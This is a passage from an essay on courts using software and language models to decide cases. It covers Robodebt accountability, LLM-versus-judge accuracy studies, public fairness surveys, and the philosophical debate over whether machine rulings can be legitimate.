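Individuals took longer to answer than the state did. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five officials and Scott Morrison, a former social services minister who later became prime minister. The NACC opened an investigation in April 2025 and published its report in March 2026. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled another department while it prepared the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and the other misled the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer them to prosecutors, because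 it lacked enough admissible evidence. It cleared the other four. Morrison welcomed the conclusion that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*.

So the state did answer for the scheme, at a cost SBS puts at more than A$2.4 billion. But it took a class action and a Royal Commission, and findings against individuals came 11 years after the events of 2015. Much of the delay arose at the first step of Bovens's sequence, where the actor has to inform the forum. The ombudsman could not judge the scheme properly because the information it had was misleading.

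People harmed by a court's software might find this harder still, because they may have to take their complaint to another part of the same court system. Welfare recipients could turn to courts independent of the department.

### Who can change every ruling at once?

Judicial independence limits how far a government may hold courts to account, and a government that controls the courts' software could get around that limit. A minister who wanted a thousand judges to favour the state in debt cases would have to influence them one by one, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. If the ministry controls the software, one update could have the same effect overnight without any judge's agreement. The minister could lawfully ask parliament to change the rule for debt cases, but then everyone could read the new rule and debate it.

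Programmers can change rules without meaning to. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes how they altered the rules of American welfare programmes while turning them into code. Colorado's system applied unlawful income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. It also asked applicants for food stamps whether they were beggars. In Massachusetts, technology specialists talked officials out of policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Citron's examples concern agencies, which usually have some power to make rules. In a court, the programmer may answer to a ministry or a company, neither of which should have a say in how judges interpret the law.

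A supplier can also affect rulings through ordinary business decisions. It might retire the language model version the court had tested and offer a replacement designed for millions of other customers. If the new model gives slightly less weight to handwritten receipts, thousands of defendants could lose money even though no one meant to influence a court.

The judiciary could own the software, or at least approve every change that might affect a result. That would keep ministers and suppliers from changing the rules on their own, but the courts would then both answer for the software and judge their own answers. An outside body with no power over rulings, like the authorities that the AI Act requires, could therefore inspect the software and publish its findings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a similar body to monitor and audit automated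 government decisions. It also wanted agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

Citron's proposals, which she calls technological due process, would give such a body something to inspect. Suppliers would publish their source code. Each system would keep an audit trail showing the facts and rules behind every small step in a decision, including who recorded the facts. Independent experts would design test cases, and agencies would run them before launch, during use and whenever a policy changed. Officials who hear appeals would be trained about automation bias and would have to explain in detail how much they relied on the computer. Agencies would not automate decisions that call for discretion.

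Citron also addresses the cost of challenging a program. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing its cost against its benefit, and she would include future benefits in that calculation. If an expert charges 20,000 euros to examine the software, a court is unlikely to order the examination over the customer's 300 euros alone. But if the same fault takes 300 euros from 200 people a month, they lose 60,000 euros a month, three times the expert's fee.

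These safeguards work best for fixed rules. With a language model, an audit trail can show whether the software received the photograph, but not reliably why the software discounted it. Someone with the power to act on the logs also has to read them. In Robodebt, the tribunal had already identified the legal problem in 2017, but senior officials had no obligation to respond. The Royal Commission recommended systems for bringing important tribunal decisions to their attention. A court could go further and require the person who can change the software to answer publicly, by a deadline, when an appeal reveals a fault in it.

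In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the Australian reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such failures.

### Which parts survive

With fixed-rule software and a good log, the court could explain the ruling to the customer as exactly as many judges do. It could tell her that the form had no field for cash payments, so the program did not deduct hers. Somebody would then have to justify leaving out the field. With a language model, the court could tell her what the software received and how often it makes mistakes, but the court's explanation of why she lost would be partly guesswork.

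In either case, nobody can justify the ruling by giving their reasons for it, because no person decided it. If she reaches an appeal court, it can replace the ruling and give its own reasons.

Individuals can still face consequences if they mishandled the system, for example by ignoring warnings or misleading an auditor. This is more likely if a statute names in advance a person who can stop the software and must answer to a body outside the court. That person would have to account for 200 wrong rulings a month, but could say little about any one of them. If a language model misread the customer's receipt but no one else's, she might get her 300 euros back and never find anyone to blame. A judge often faces no consequences for an isolated mistake either, but the customer would at least know who had overlooked her receipt.

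## How do machine rulings compare with judges' rulings, and do people accept them?

The quality of machine rulings and the public's acceptance of them are separate questions, because people might distrust software that rules as well as a judge or trust software that rules badly. Researchers measure quality by giving models cases that judges have decided. They usually measure acceptance by describing a court procedure to members of the public and asking how fair it seems.

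### Precedent or sympathy

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same point).

GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Law students had responded in the same way, but the judges had followed sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like a judge, but none worked. They concluded that it was a "formalist" judge, one who applies the rules and disregards everything else.

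The experiment measured the judges' behaviour imprecisely because its 31 judges were split across four versions, with only about eight in each. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4o several times since. But Posner described the same pattern in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* A further experiment concerned choice of law, the rules that determine which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. Judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The AI models were completely consistent and made no mistakes.

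Posner doubts that rigidity makes the models better judges. He pointed out that law students are rigid too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also argued that models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges' decisions.

Whether rigidity is a fault depends on which facts the law makes relevant. A defendant's likeable character has no obvious bearing on whether a lower court followed precedent, so in the war crimes appeal GPT-4o arguably followed the law more closely than the judges did. But a sentencing judge usually has a legal duty to weigh the defendant's circumstances, and a model that ignores them gets the law wrong.

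### Criminal cases in 2026

In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on this difference. They collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries and used 128 for the final evaluation. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments. One reproduced the court's decision, one applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one argued from the story, using legal grounds that the record did not support. The researchers checked which of the three came closest to the model's outcome.

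GPT-5.6's rulings were closest to the real court's decision in 120 of the 128 cases (93.75%). It named exactly the right charge in 89% of cases and exactly the right sentence in 85%. Three other commercial models came closest to the court's decision in 84% to 91% of cases. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the figure was between 34% and 66%. Seven of GPT-5.6's eight misses were closest to the rigid judgment, so the formalism that Posner and Saran described persists, but only in a small share of cases. The open-weight models more often erred the other way, by relying on unsupported grounds.

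These results are impressive, but the conditions favoured the models. The researchers assembled each case into a single document and supplied the candidate statutes and comparable precedents. A court's software would have to work with whatever the parties uploaded. The cases were also public, so some may have been in the models' training data, although the researchers changed the participants' names and withheld the outcomes.

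The form of the evidence also mattered. When the researchers replaced audio recordings with written descriptions in a system built on one of the smaller models, its average score fell by 24 points. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that simulated judgments in civil disputes became less stable when the model had weaker legal materials and less firmly established facts. A small claim with a blurred photograph and two short statements may therefore be harder for a model than a serious crime with a well-prepared file.

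### Agreement, consistency and correctness

The 93.75% figure measures agreement with courts. It does not measure whether the system gives the same answer every time, or whether it gives the answer the law requires.

A machine ruling can match a judge's ruling and still be wrong. If a judge overlooks the receipt and orders the plumber's customer to pay 900 euros, software that orders the same amount is also wrong. Consistency doesn't make rulings correct either, since a program that never processes receipts would order the full amount every time. And because competent judges can disagree, we need to know how often a second judge would have reached the same outcome before we can tell whether 93.75% is high.

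Ordinary people are sometimes a better comparison than judges. Many legal tests depend on whether someone behaved reasonably, and a court may want to know what ordinary people would say. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 such questions to 26 models and to human participants, and found that the models' answers generally tracked the human ones. This suggests that models can handle some vague standards, which fixed rules handle badly. It does not show that the majority view is the correct reading of the law in a particular case.

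Models may already be more consistent than people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports much more disagreement among people than among models, even across different model families, settings and prompt wordings. Earlier research found that a model could change its answer when asked the same question again. Both findings can be true if models agree on most questions but vary on the close ones, which litigants are most likely to fight over. Agreement among models is weak evidence of correctness, because models trained on similar texts may make the same mistake.

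Correctness is the hardest to measure, which is partly why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concentrated their review on risk scores. Researchers can find out whether a released defendant was arrested again, but they have no comparable way to check whether a legal opinion was right. The choice-of-law experiment came closest to such a check because its rules gave a definite answer. None of these experiments tested whether a model can judge which party to a small claim is telling the truth about a cash payment.

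### A day in robot court

Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, lists four things that make a legal procedure seem fair to people, according to the psychologist Tom Tyler: a chance to put their case ("voice"), an authority that is trying to be fair to them ("trust"), respectful treatment ("standing") and even-handedness ("neutrality"). People who think the procedure was fair accept the result more readily, even when they lose. Lopes argues that AI can damage these perceptions in ways that human judging does not.

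In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) compared how fair people find legal procedures when a human or an algorithm decides. In their first experiment, in September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read about a man called John who had lost a case over a camera refund, been refused bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was reached. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

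In the first experiment, participants rated the algorithm's decisions 0.466 points lower for fairness, on average, than a human's. In a second experiment with 5,086 people, limited to the bail case, the gap was 0.578 points, or about a third of a standard deviation, which is clear but not enormous. In the first experiment, the type of case mattered more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. Participants gave a sentence passed by an algorithm about 4.4 points for fairness, and a refund decision by a human arbitrator about 3.6. They may have disliked that the retailer's terms forced the customer into arbitration.

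Participants rated both human judges and algorithms as fairer when they held a hearing. In the second experiment, a hearing raised the human judge's score from 4.59 to 4.95 and the algorithm's from 4.08 to 4.30. Adding a hearing only to the algorithm's process therefore closed nearly half of the gap between them, but the gap was no smaller when both held hearings. Making the decision easy to follow had a similar effect. Participants rated an algorithm with a hearing and an easy-to-follow decision about as fair as a human judge with neither.

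Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", and it could matter for small claims, which human judges often decide without a hearing. However, participants in the experiment read that the decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result. Fixed-rule software can offer this level of explanation, but a language model cannot do so reliably.

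The researchers also estimated how much different perceptions contributed to the algorithm's lower ratings. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, the feeling that the judge understood John's perspective for 12%, and voice for only 2%. If these estimates are right, Lopes's concern about voice matters less than whether people think the software gets cases right. But the estimates depend on statistical assumptions that the researchers could not check, and almost a third of the gap remained unexplained. Participants also thought the algorithm made more mistakes than the human, even though they had read that both were very accurate, so publishing a low error rate may not be enough for a court to win people over.

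### Trust, and willingness to go to court

The gap was wider when people imagined their own case. In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to imagine that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce, and that either an experienced local judge or a fully automated system would handle the case. In the larger of two experiments, with 1,214 participants, average trust was 6.58 out of 9 for the judge and 5.65 for the algorithm, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Willingness to take the case to court fell from 8.3 with the judge to 5.36 with the algorithm on an 11-point scale. This difference of about one standard deviation is large, especially since the spouses had no dispute.

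Participants did expect the algorithm to be faster and cheaper. They trusted it even less when the case involved emotional difficulties, such as a partner's mental health problems, but not when it involved complicated property arrangements. Debt claims look more like the property cases, which is mildly encouraging for courts that want to automate them. But willingness to go to court is a measure only for people who can choose whether to use an automated court, which the plumber can do but his customer cannot.

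### Newer surveys, and what consistency buys

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that people are wary, and give more detail about what they want. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed a representative sample of 488 Germans about using generative AI to give legal advice and to settle a conflict in place of a judge. Participants named a wide range of risks and benefits and weighed them against each other. The researchers also cite an earlier German survey of 71 possible uses of AI, in which people saw deciding legal cases as high in risk and limited in benefit.

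However, *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch participants rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in some important judicial matters. People can find a decision useful and still consider it risky. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* reports that acceptance varies systematically with what a case is about as well as with who is asked.

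In a survey experiment, *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* found that people considered AI in court more acceptable if it always gave the same output for the same input. The same was true if it could empathise with the people involved and understand their motives.

Consistency alone may therefore not be enough for people to accept machine rulings. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that models have become technically consistent without winning social acceptance, because people also expect a court to respond to the particulars of their case. Their argument relies on other people's surveys, and some of the figures don't fit it well. For instance, the 35% they give for trust in judicial decisions seems to describe confidence in the court system generally, which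 would make it no evidence about AI. The experiment is better evidence, and it suggests that people value consistency but want more from a court.

### A machine alone or a machine with a judge

Most of these experiments compare a human judge with a machine. A court considering automation would learn more from comparing a machine on its own with a machine under human supervision.

In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel divided a case into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing the decision and carrying it out. The people they surveyed generally considered algorithms fairer at the first stage than at the later ones. This suggests that a court would meet less resistance if it used software only to gather information and left the rest to a judge.

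Barysė and Sarel cite research that made this comparison directly, though for decisions by public authorities and not by courts. Participants read about predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. They rated decisions as fairer the more a person was involved. Decisions made entirely by machine scored lowest, and those in which a closely involved person used a machine's prediction scored highest.

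People can still be suspicious of AI in court when a judge makes the decision. In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, a US experiment published in 2025, participants rated judges who relied on their own expertise as fairer and more legitimate than judges who used AI. Courts may therefore lose some public confidence if their judges use AI, and would probably lose more if they removed the judge.

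None of these experiments seems to have described software that rules alone while people test it, audit samples of its rulings and can switch it off, so nobody knows whether system-level oversight would reassure the public. It might, because the largest part of the gap in the robot-court experiment came from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness, which an audit addresses. But an audit is harder to picture than a judge reading a file, and an assurance of accuracy had not convinced participants.

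### How far the evidence goes

Almost everyone in these experiments judged an imaginary case, with none of their own money or freedom at stake. They had read a few paragraphs from the researchers explaining how the system worked, but a real defendant would often not know whether software had decided their case, let alone how accurate it was.

People can also prefer one kind of decision-maker but view the other's decisions more favourably, so asking them only which judge they would choose can miss how they view the rulings. Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, ran a laboratory experiment on how to redistribute income among participants. More than 60% preferred an algorithm to a person as the decision-maker, and not because they feared human bias. Yet participants viewed people's decisions more favourably than the algorithm's.

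The robot-court experiments also took place before most people had used a language model. Familiarity might since have made AI judges seem more normal, or shown people that chatbots can be confidently wrong. Yalcin and colleagues call for research on repeated exposure and warn against applying their American results to other countries. They note that an algorithm might look better where people have little trust in the courts.

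*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Americans generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority population did. People who expect bias from a judge have less to lose by having a machine decide, so this approval may reflect distrust of the courts they know more than trust in the software.

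### Why acceptance can mislead

People can accept a bad system. In the experiments, a hearing made the algorithm seem fairer, and earlier research on human decision-makers found that having a say can make a procedure seem fair even when it has little influence on the result. A court could thus raise its approval ratings by letting defendants make statements that have no effect on the software's ruling. A lack of objections is even weaker evidence that a system is good, since Estonian debtors rarely objected to payment orders although many of the claims rested on false data.

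People can also reject a good system. Participants gave the algorithm lower ratings for accuracy without good reason, and a court that followed their preference might keep slower and less consistent judges. In the Los Angeles debt cases, human reviewers let through claims that should have failed, though the public would presumably have trusted them more than software.

Acceptance still matters in practice, because people who consider a court fair are more likely to obey it and to bring their disputes to it. But acceptance doesn't show whether the software rules well or whether its rulings deserve to be obeyed. If the customer gets a polite hearing, a clear explanation and an order to pay 900 euros, she may well consider the procedure fair, even though she owed only 600.

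## Can a ruling be legitimate if no person weighed the case?

People can be obliged to obey a ruling even if it is wrong. If a judge honestly overlooks the receipt and orders the plumber's customer to pay 900 euros, the customer can appeal, but most people would agree that she has to pay if she doesn't. The order binds her because of who made it and how they made it.

If software makes the same mistake, she faces the same bill, but whether she has the same duty to pay it depends on why people are obliged to obey a judge's order. Defenders of machine rulings mostly point to how well a court decides cases overall. Critics point to things a court owes each party, such as a hearing or an honest reason, which it doesn't provide just by deciding well on average.

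### Judging the opinion and not its author

The best-known defence of automated rulings is Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He assumes that people want sound decisions from a judge, and that a judge's oath, training and character matter only because they help produce such decisions. He argues that the best available sign of a sound legal decision is that it persuades competent readers who don't know who wrote it. He concludes that a court should let software decide if it persuades such readers at least as often as an ordinary judge does.

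He would test this with a competition named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The software and perhaps ten average judges would write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, would assess them without knowing which came from the software. The software would only have to match the average of the judges it might replace.

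Volokh argues directly for replacing individual review with system-level oversight, and he compares the change to a promotion. A law firm checks every brief a junior lawyer writes until it trusts the lawyer enough to make them a partner and stop checking. He calls this a switch from retail to wholesale evaluation. A court could likewise read every draft for some years and, if it almost never needed to change one, let the software rule. He would repeat the competition about every three years, as new versions of the software appear.

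In 2019, software that could persuade a blind panel was a thought experiment that might never become real. The best models now agree with courts in most criminal cases when someone has prepared the file well. This makes such software look much less remote, although a model could agree with a court's decision and still fail to persuade a blind panel.

Persuasiveness is a poor test of whether an opinion gets the facts right. An opinion that orders the customer to pay 900 euros and never mentions her receipt could persuade anyone who hasn't seen the file. Volokh allows for this by testing fact-finding separately, on cases where the testers know the truth from evidence they have kept from the contestants. A harder problem is that his AI judge would write arguments for every possible result and choose the most persuasive. Developers who train a program to win over a panel might make it better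 at persuading without making it better at law, and the panel couldn't tell. He answers, correctly, that the people who choose human judges have the same weakness, but developers can tune a program to a panel's tastes over far more attempts than any human candidate could make.

Volokh's argument shows that nobody can dismiss a sound legal analysis just because a machine wrote it. It proves more than that only if a court owes the parties nothing except good results. Volokh accepts that his approach is a form of utilitarianism, since he asks which kind of judging produces the results people want.

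Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, makes a similar argument to textualists, who think judges should apply only the words the legislature enacted and add nothing of their own. He imagines a republic, founded in 2030, in which human legislators write the laws and a language model called "Judge.AI" applies them. By then AI interprets legal texts far better than the median federal judge, and it can also give advisory opinions before anyone acts. He argues that textualists have to approve of this, predicts that most won't, and tells those who don't that this "means you're not a textualist". Their disapproval could also mean that even textualists expect a judge to do more than read.

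### A machine ruling or no ruling

Many people with a good claim never take it to court because a lawyer would cost more than they could win. Software could rule on such claims cheaply, which is why Volokh expects AI judges to make the legal system more accessible to poor and middle-class litigants. If a ruling of ordinary quality is better than none, a court should not withhold one just because no judge is available.

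The evidence that technology has this effect is thin. *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology* (Tashea, 2026) reviews two decades of efforts to close the "justice gap", the difference between the legal help people need and what they get. Governments and others have invested heavily in digital records, online dispute resolution and AI legal tools, but few researchers have rigorously tested whether these work as intended.

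The argument is also made from the claimant's point of view. The plumber wants his 900 euros, so a ruling is better for him than none, but his customer would have been better off without one, at least if it is wrong. In debt cases most claimants are companies, so cheaper rulings may mainly give them more orders against people who don't reply. A court could check this by recording who files the additional claims. If lenders file nearly all of them, the software has done little for people who couldn't afford a lawyer.

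A legislature can't rely too freely on the access argument either, because it decides how many judges to pay for. But no legislature will pay a judge to spend a day on a dispute over 50 euros. The argument is therefore most convincing when an individual brings a small claim against a company that can read the ruling and demand a judge if it disagrees. It shows why an imperfect procedure may be worth having, but the company still needs some reason to regard the result as binding.

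### Who may decide in the state's name?

A judge's order to pay binds the customer because the constitution and the law gave that judge the power to decide. Nobody has appointed the software, and it can't swear an oath or hold an office. On this argument, its order has no authority, even if the sum is right.

The usual reply is that a legislature can give legal effect to a procedure as well as to a person's decision. Germany's parliament did this for payment orders. A debtor who asks why such an order binds her can look up the provision, which her elected representatives passed.

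Volokh accepts that introducing AI judges in the United States would require a constitutional amendment, except perhaps in some posts that Congress created by statute. The Constitution requires judges to take an oath and receive a salary, and he reads it as assuming that they are human. He thinks an amendment should be required, because such a large change ought to have more than a bare majority behind it and follow long experience with AI in lesser roles.

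This objection rules out rulings by software that a court adopts on its own initiative, but not every machine ruling. It might also limit what a legislature can delegate to software. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, distinguish the dignity of judicial office from the dignity that every human being has. Someone who values the office for its own sake could object to a statute that strips it of its function, even if no individual party is worse off.

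Oversight of the system can confirm that the software now running is the version the legislature approved and that no ministry has altered it, but it can't create authority that the law hasn't granted. Adding a human reviewer doesn't solve this unless that person has the power to judge, which Estonia's payment-order officials lacked.

### Being heard

The Quebec court that annulled an arbitration award drafted by AI relied on the maxim that whoever decides must hear. Before a state takes someone's money or liberty, it should let them answer, and the answer counts only if the decision-maker takes it seriously. Software processes what a party submits without caring whether it is true or what it means to them, so a party whose case went only to software has not been heard.

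A hearing can matter because it gives the court information. The customer knows about the 300 euros, and the court needs to know about them too. Software can meet this need if it takes her receipt into account, and a supervisor can test whether it does.

A hearing can also matter as a sign of respect, but Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that human decisions are more respectful than automated ones. A welfare claimant or a defendant in a busy criminal court may stand before a stranger who lists their failings in public, takes a dislike to them and decides the case in minutes. An impersonal decision might spare them that. Huq also argues that the law rarely protects participation for its own sake. For example, the right of American defendants to choose a lawyer to speak for them protects their choice of representative more than their own participation.

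Huq admits he may not have a complete answer to the legal scholar T.R.S. Allan, who argues that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance because it treats them as equals who can answer for their conduct. Huq is not convinced that a state needs each citizen's personal involvement to be legitimate. Examples of rude judges won't persuade readers who think it does, since the remedy for a bad hearing may be a better hearing.

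A right to a human judge on request fits this argument well. Claimants who dread the courtroom can leave the case to the software, and those who want to speak to a judge in person can ask to. But the judge must hear them before the order takes effect, or at least be free to decide the case afresh, and asking must not cost more than the claim is worth. Having a judge review every file would add nothing for a debtor who stays silent, because a judge who reads only the creditor's form hasn't heard the debtor either.

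### Those who judge should be open to judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that because citizens in a democracy govern themselves, those who judge others should be people who could one day be defendants themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could face the same charge, which gives the juror a reason to think "there but for the grace of god". Software cannot be a defendant, so they conclude that it should not be a judge, however accurate it is, until the legal system also has robot defendants.

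Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that this shared exposure makes mercy possible. They regard mercy as central to a humane legal system and think that no machine could show it, even in principle. They would keep human judgment in some areas even if machines produced better results by every measure.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that exchanging roles between judge and judged is a formal ideal that serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. One such end might be to stop a privileged class from imposing burdens it will never bear. Human judges could form such a class, but software has no class interest to protect, so it would be enough for the people who write its rules to live under its rulings. Many human judges are also exposed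 to these burdens mostly in theory, since a judge with a secure salary is unlikely ever to face eviction.

Mercy is harder to replace. Volokh says that courts need merciful judgments rather than merciful judges, and that a panel could pick the opinions it finds most compassionate without knowing who or what wrote them. Huq points out that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. But a person can still have a reasonable claim to a judge who is able to grant it. Similarly, prisoners have no right to a pardon, but a state that abolished pardons would take something away from all of them, including those it would never have pardoned.

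This argument is strong for criminal punishment but weak for debt collection, where a judge normally can't forgive the 600 euros that the customer owes. Supervisors can be fellow citizens who live under the same law as the defendant, but they can't show mercy to someone whose file they have never opened. Where mercy is appropriate, the decision must be made by a person who knows the individual case. A right to request human review is a weaker protection, because the defendants who most need mercy may be the least able to make the request.

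### The case that does not fit the rule

A tenant falls three months behind with the rent because she has been in a coma. A rule that allows eviction after three months of arrears covers her, but its drafters probably never considered a situation like hers, so someone has to notice that her case is different.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, describes the ideal of individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Software that follows rules or learns from past cases always generalises, so in his view only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal.

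Huq answers that people generalise too, and that a program can take in as much individual detail as a judge. Where the law has fixed the relevant facts in advance, as with a speed limit of 50, an unusual story makes no legal difference, whether a person or a program decides the case. And if a program ignores a fact that matters, he would rather correct the program for everyone than send one person to a judge.

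He does see a difference between predicting the future and assigning blame for the past. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, in another room, assumes it is blue now. A friend walks past and sees it is blue. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have changed if the screen had been another colour. A court that relied on the owner's kind of evidence could hold people liable whatever they had done. For instance, if most debtors who claim to have paid in cash are lying, software might reject every such claim, including the true ones.

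Huq treats this mainly as the state's problem, because people have less reason to obey the law if their conduct doesn't affect the result. But the customer would surely have a complaint of her own, since she paid and nothing she did could have changed the ruling. His reply was easier to make about the software of 2020, which governments used mostly to predict things such as whether a defendant would reoffend, whereas courts spend much of their time deciding what happened.

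Other writers accept part of the objection without insisting on a judge in every case. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging a data-driven rule by how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm it can do. Solove and Matsumi (2024) are more sceptical of machines. They say machines rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. They also warn that people often review an algorithm's output badly.

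Language models weaken the claim that software can't detect exceptions. A model given the words "I was in a coma" may well treat them as important, even if no programmer planned for them. But a supervisor can't easily confirm that it will, because testers can check only for exceptions they have thought of, and nobody thought of the tenant's. She can ask for a human if she knows that the law might make allowances and is well enough to write. If she is too ill, only a person who examines her case before the order takes effect could help, but the landlord's papers might not mention that she was in hospital.

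### Reasons written after the result

A party who loses is entitled to know why. A language model can produce a page of plausible reasons, but those reasons may have played no part in the ruling, in which case the court has not explained why she lost.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even if an AI accurately predicted how a good judge would decide a case, it would do so from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Those are not the considerations that should settle a legal dispute. His objection would apply even if the software were never wrong.

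Volokh replies that human judges, too, often can't say with confidence why they believed one witness over another, so they react first and then write an explanation they hope will persuade. He would accept an AI judge that gave the most persuasive case for its ruling without claiming to describe how it reached that ruling. Huq adds that courts make many decisions with little or no explanation, for example when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He also regards the choices people made when they designed and trained a program as a kind of reason given in advance.

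Design choices won't satisfy the customer, who wants to know about her receipt. The comparison with judges is better, but it misses that an AI judge can't be sincere, a difference Volokh himself acknowledges. A human judge who writes "the receipt is not credible" asserts something, and does wrong if it is a lie. Writing can also change a judge's mind. A judge who tries to explain why the receipt doesn't count may find no explanation and reduce the award.

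For other purposes, generated reasons can be good enough. If they cite the right statute and describe the evidence accurately, the customer can check them and build an appeal on them. A supervisor can also test whether they match what affected the result. If the software writes that the customer lost because her receipt has no date, the supervisor can add a date and run the case again, several times if the answers vary. If she still loses every time, the missing date was probably not the reason. Nobody can test a judge's reasons this way. Oversight of the system can therefore do a good deal to keep stated reasons accurate, though it can't make them a person's reasons for the ruling. A judge who takes the case at the customer's request can give their own reasons, but only for a new decision.

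### How the law changes

*Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) describes a harm that might not appear in any single case. It contrasts "equitable justice", in which a judge uses moral discretion to do right in each case, with "codified justice", which favours standard rules. AI suits codified justice because it is efficient and at least looks impartial. As courts use more AI, lawyers and the public may come to value standardisation more, which makes further automation easier to accept. Eventually, people might stop missing the lost discretion. Re and Solow-Niederman expect the greatest effect in criminal justice and in appeals, where discretion matters most.

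Discretion also helps the law to develop. A judge who sees that a rule produces an unjust result may interpret it differently, and later courts may follow. Volokh quotes a warning, from an unpublished draft of the article, that AI adjudicators could be "fundamentally unchanging" while the world around them changed.

Volokh thinks machines might adapt faster than human judges, who can hold on for decades to the values they grew up with, because a court could replace its AI judge every three years. To prevent sudden swings, he suggests that the human evaluators who choose each version serve staggered 18-year terms. He also suggests that a council of people could review the most controversial constitutional decisions. Huq accepts that human decisions can keep the law open to revision, but thinks other institutions could do this too.

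These proposals give people the power to change the law's direction, but don't explain how they would learn that a rule had gone wrong. Judges learn this by deciding cases. An evaluator who reviews test cases every three years might never come across a case like that of the tenant in a coma. Appeals would reveal some of these cases, but far too few debtors in Estonia objected for appeals to be enough on their own.

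Judges wouldn't need to read every file to find unjust rules. A court with 20,000 small claims a month could assign 200 of them at random to judges, who would decide them from the beginning and report software errors and rules that seemed unjust. An appeal court or the legislature would then have to respond to those reports. This would be system-level oversight that covered the law as well as the program's accuracy. It would also keep some judges in practice.

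### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision because he thinks it would often leave people worse off as a group. He begins with a case that seems to support such a right. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was denied housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into the result.

People whom the machine treated correctly can also use a right to human review. Huq calls them the Elizabeth Taylors. Officials can't easily tell them apart from people the machine wronged, and those who appeal may be the ones with money and education rather than the strongest cases. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge low grades that their children deserved. If flawed reviewers raise those grades, the total number of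 errors goes up.

Letting parties ask for a judge can raise or lower the number of wrong rulings, depending on who asks. Suppose software gets 200 of 20,000 rulings wrong. Sixty of the wronged parties ask for a judge, who corrects 50 of the rulings. A thousand parties with correct rulings also ask, and the judge wrongly changes 8% of theirs, which adds 80 errors. The court now has 230 wrong rulings. If only 300 parties with correct rulings had asked, the judge would have added 24 errors and the total would have fallen to 174.

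Huq supports his pessimism with research showing that when probation officers changed the results of risk-assessment tools, they made those results less accurate. He also points to the American federal sentencing guidelines, a simple algorithm that judges had to follow until the Supreme Court made it advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Judges may have been fitting sentences more closely to individuals rather than making more errors, but Huq doubts it.

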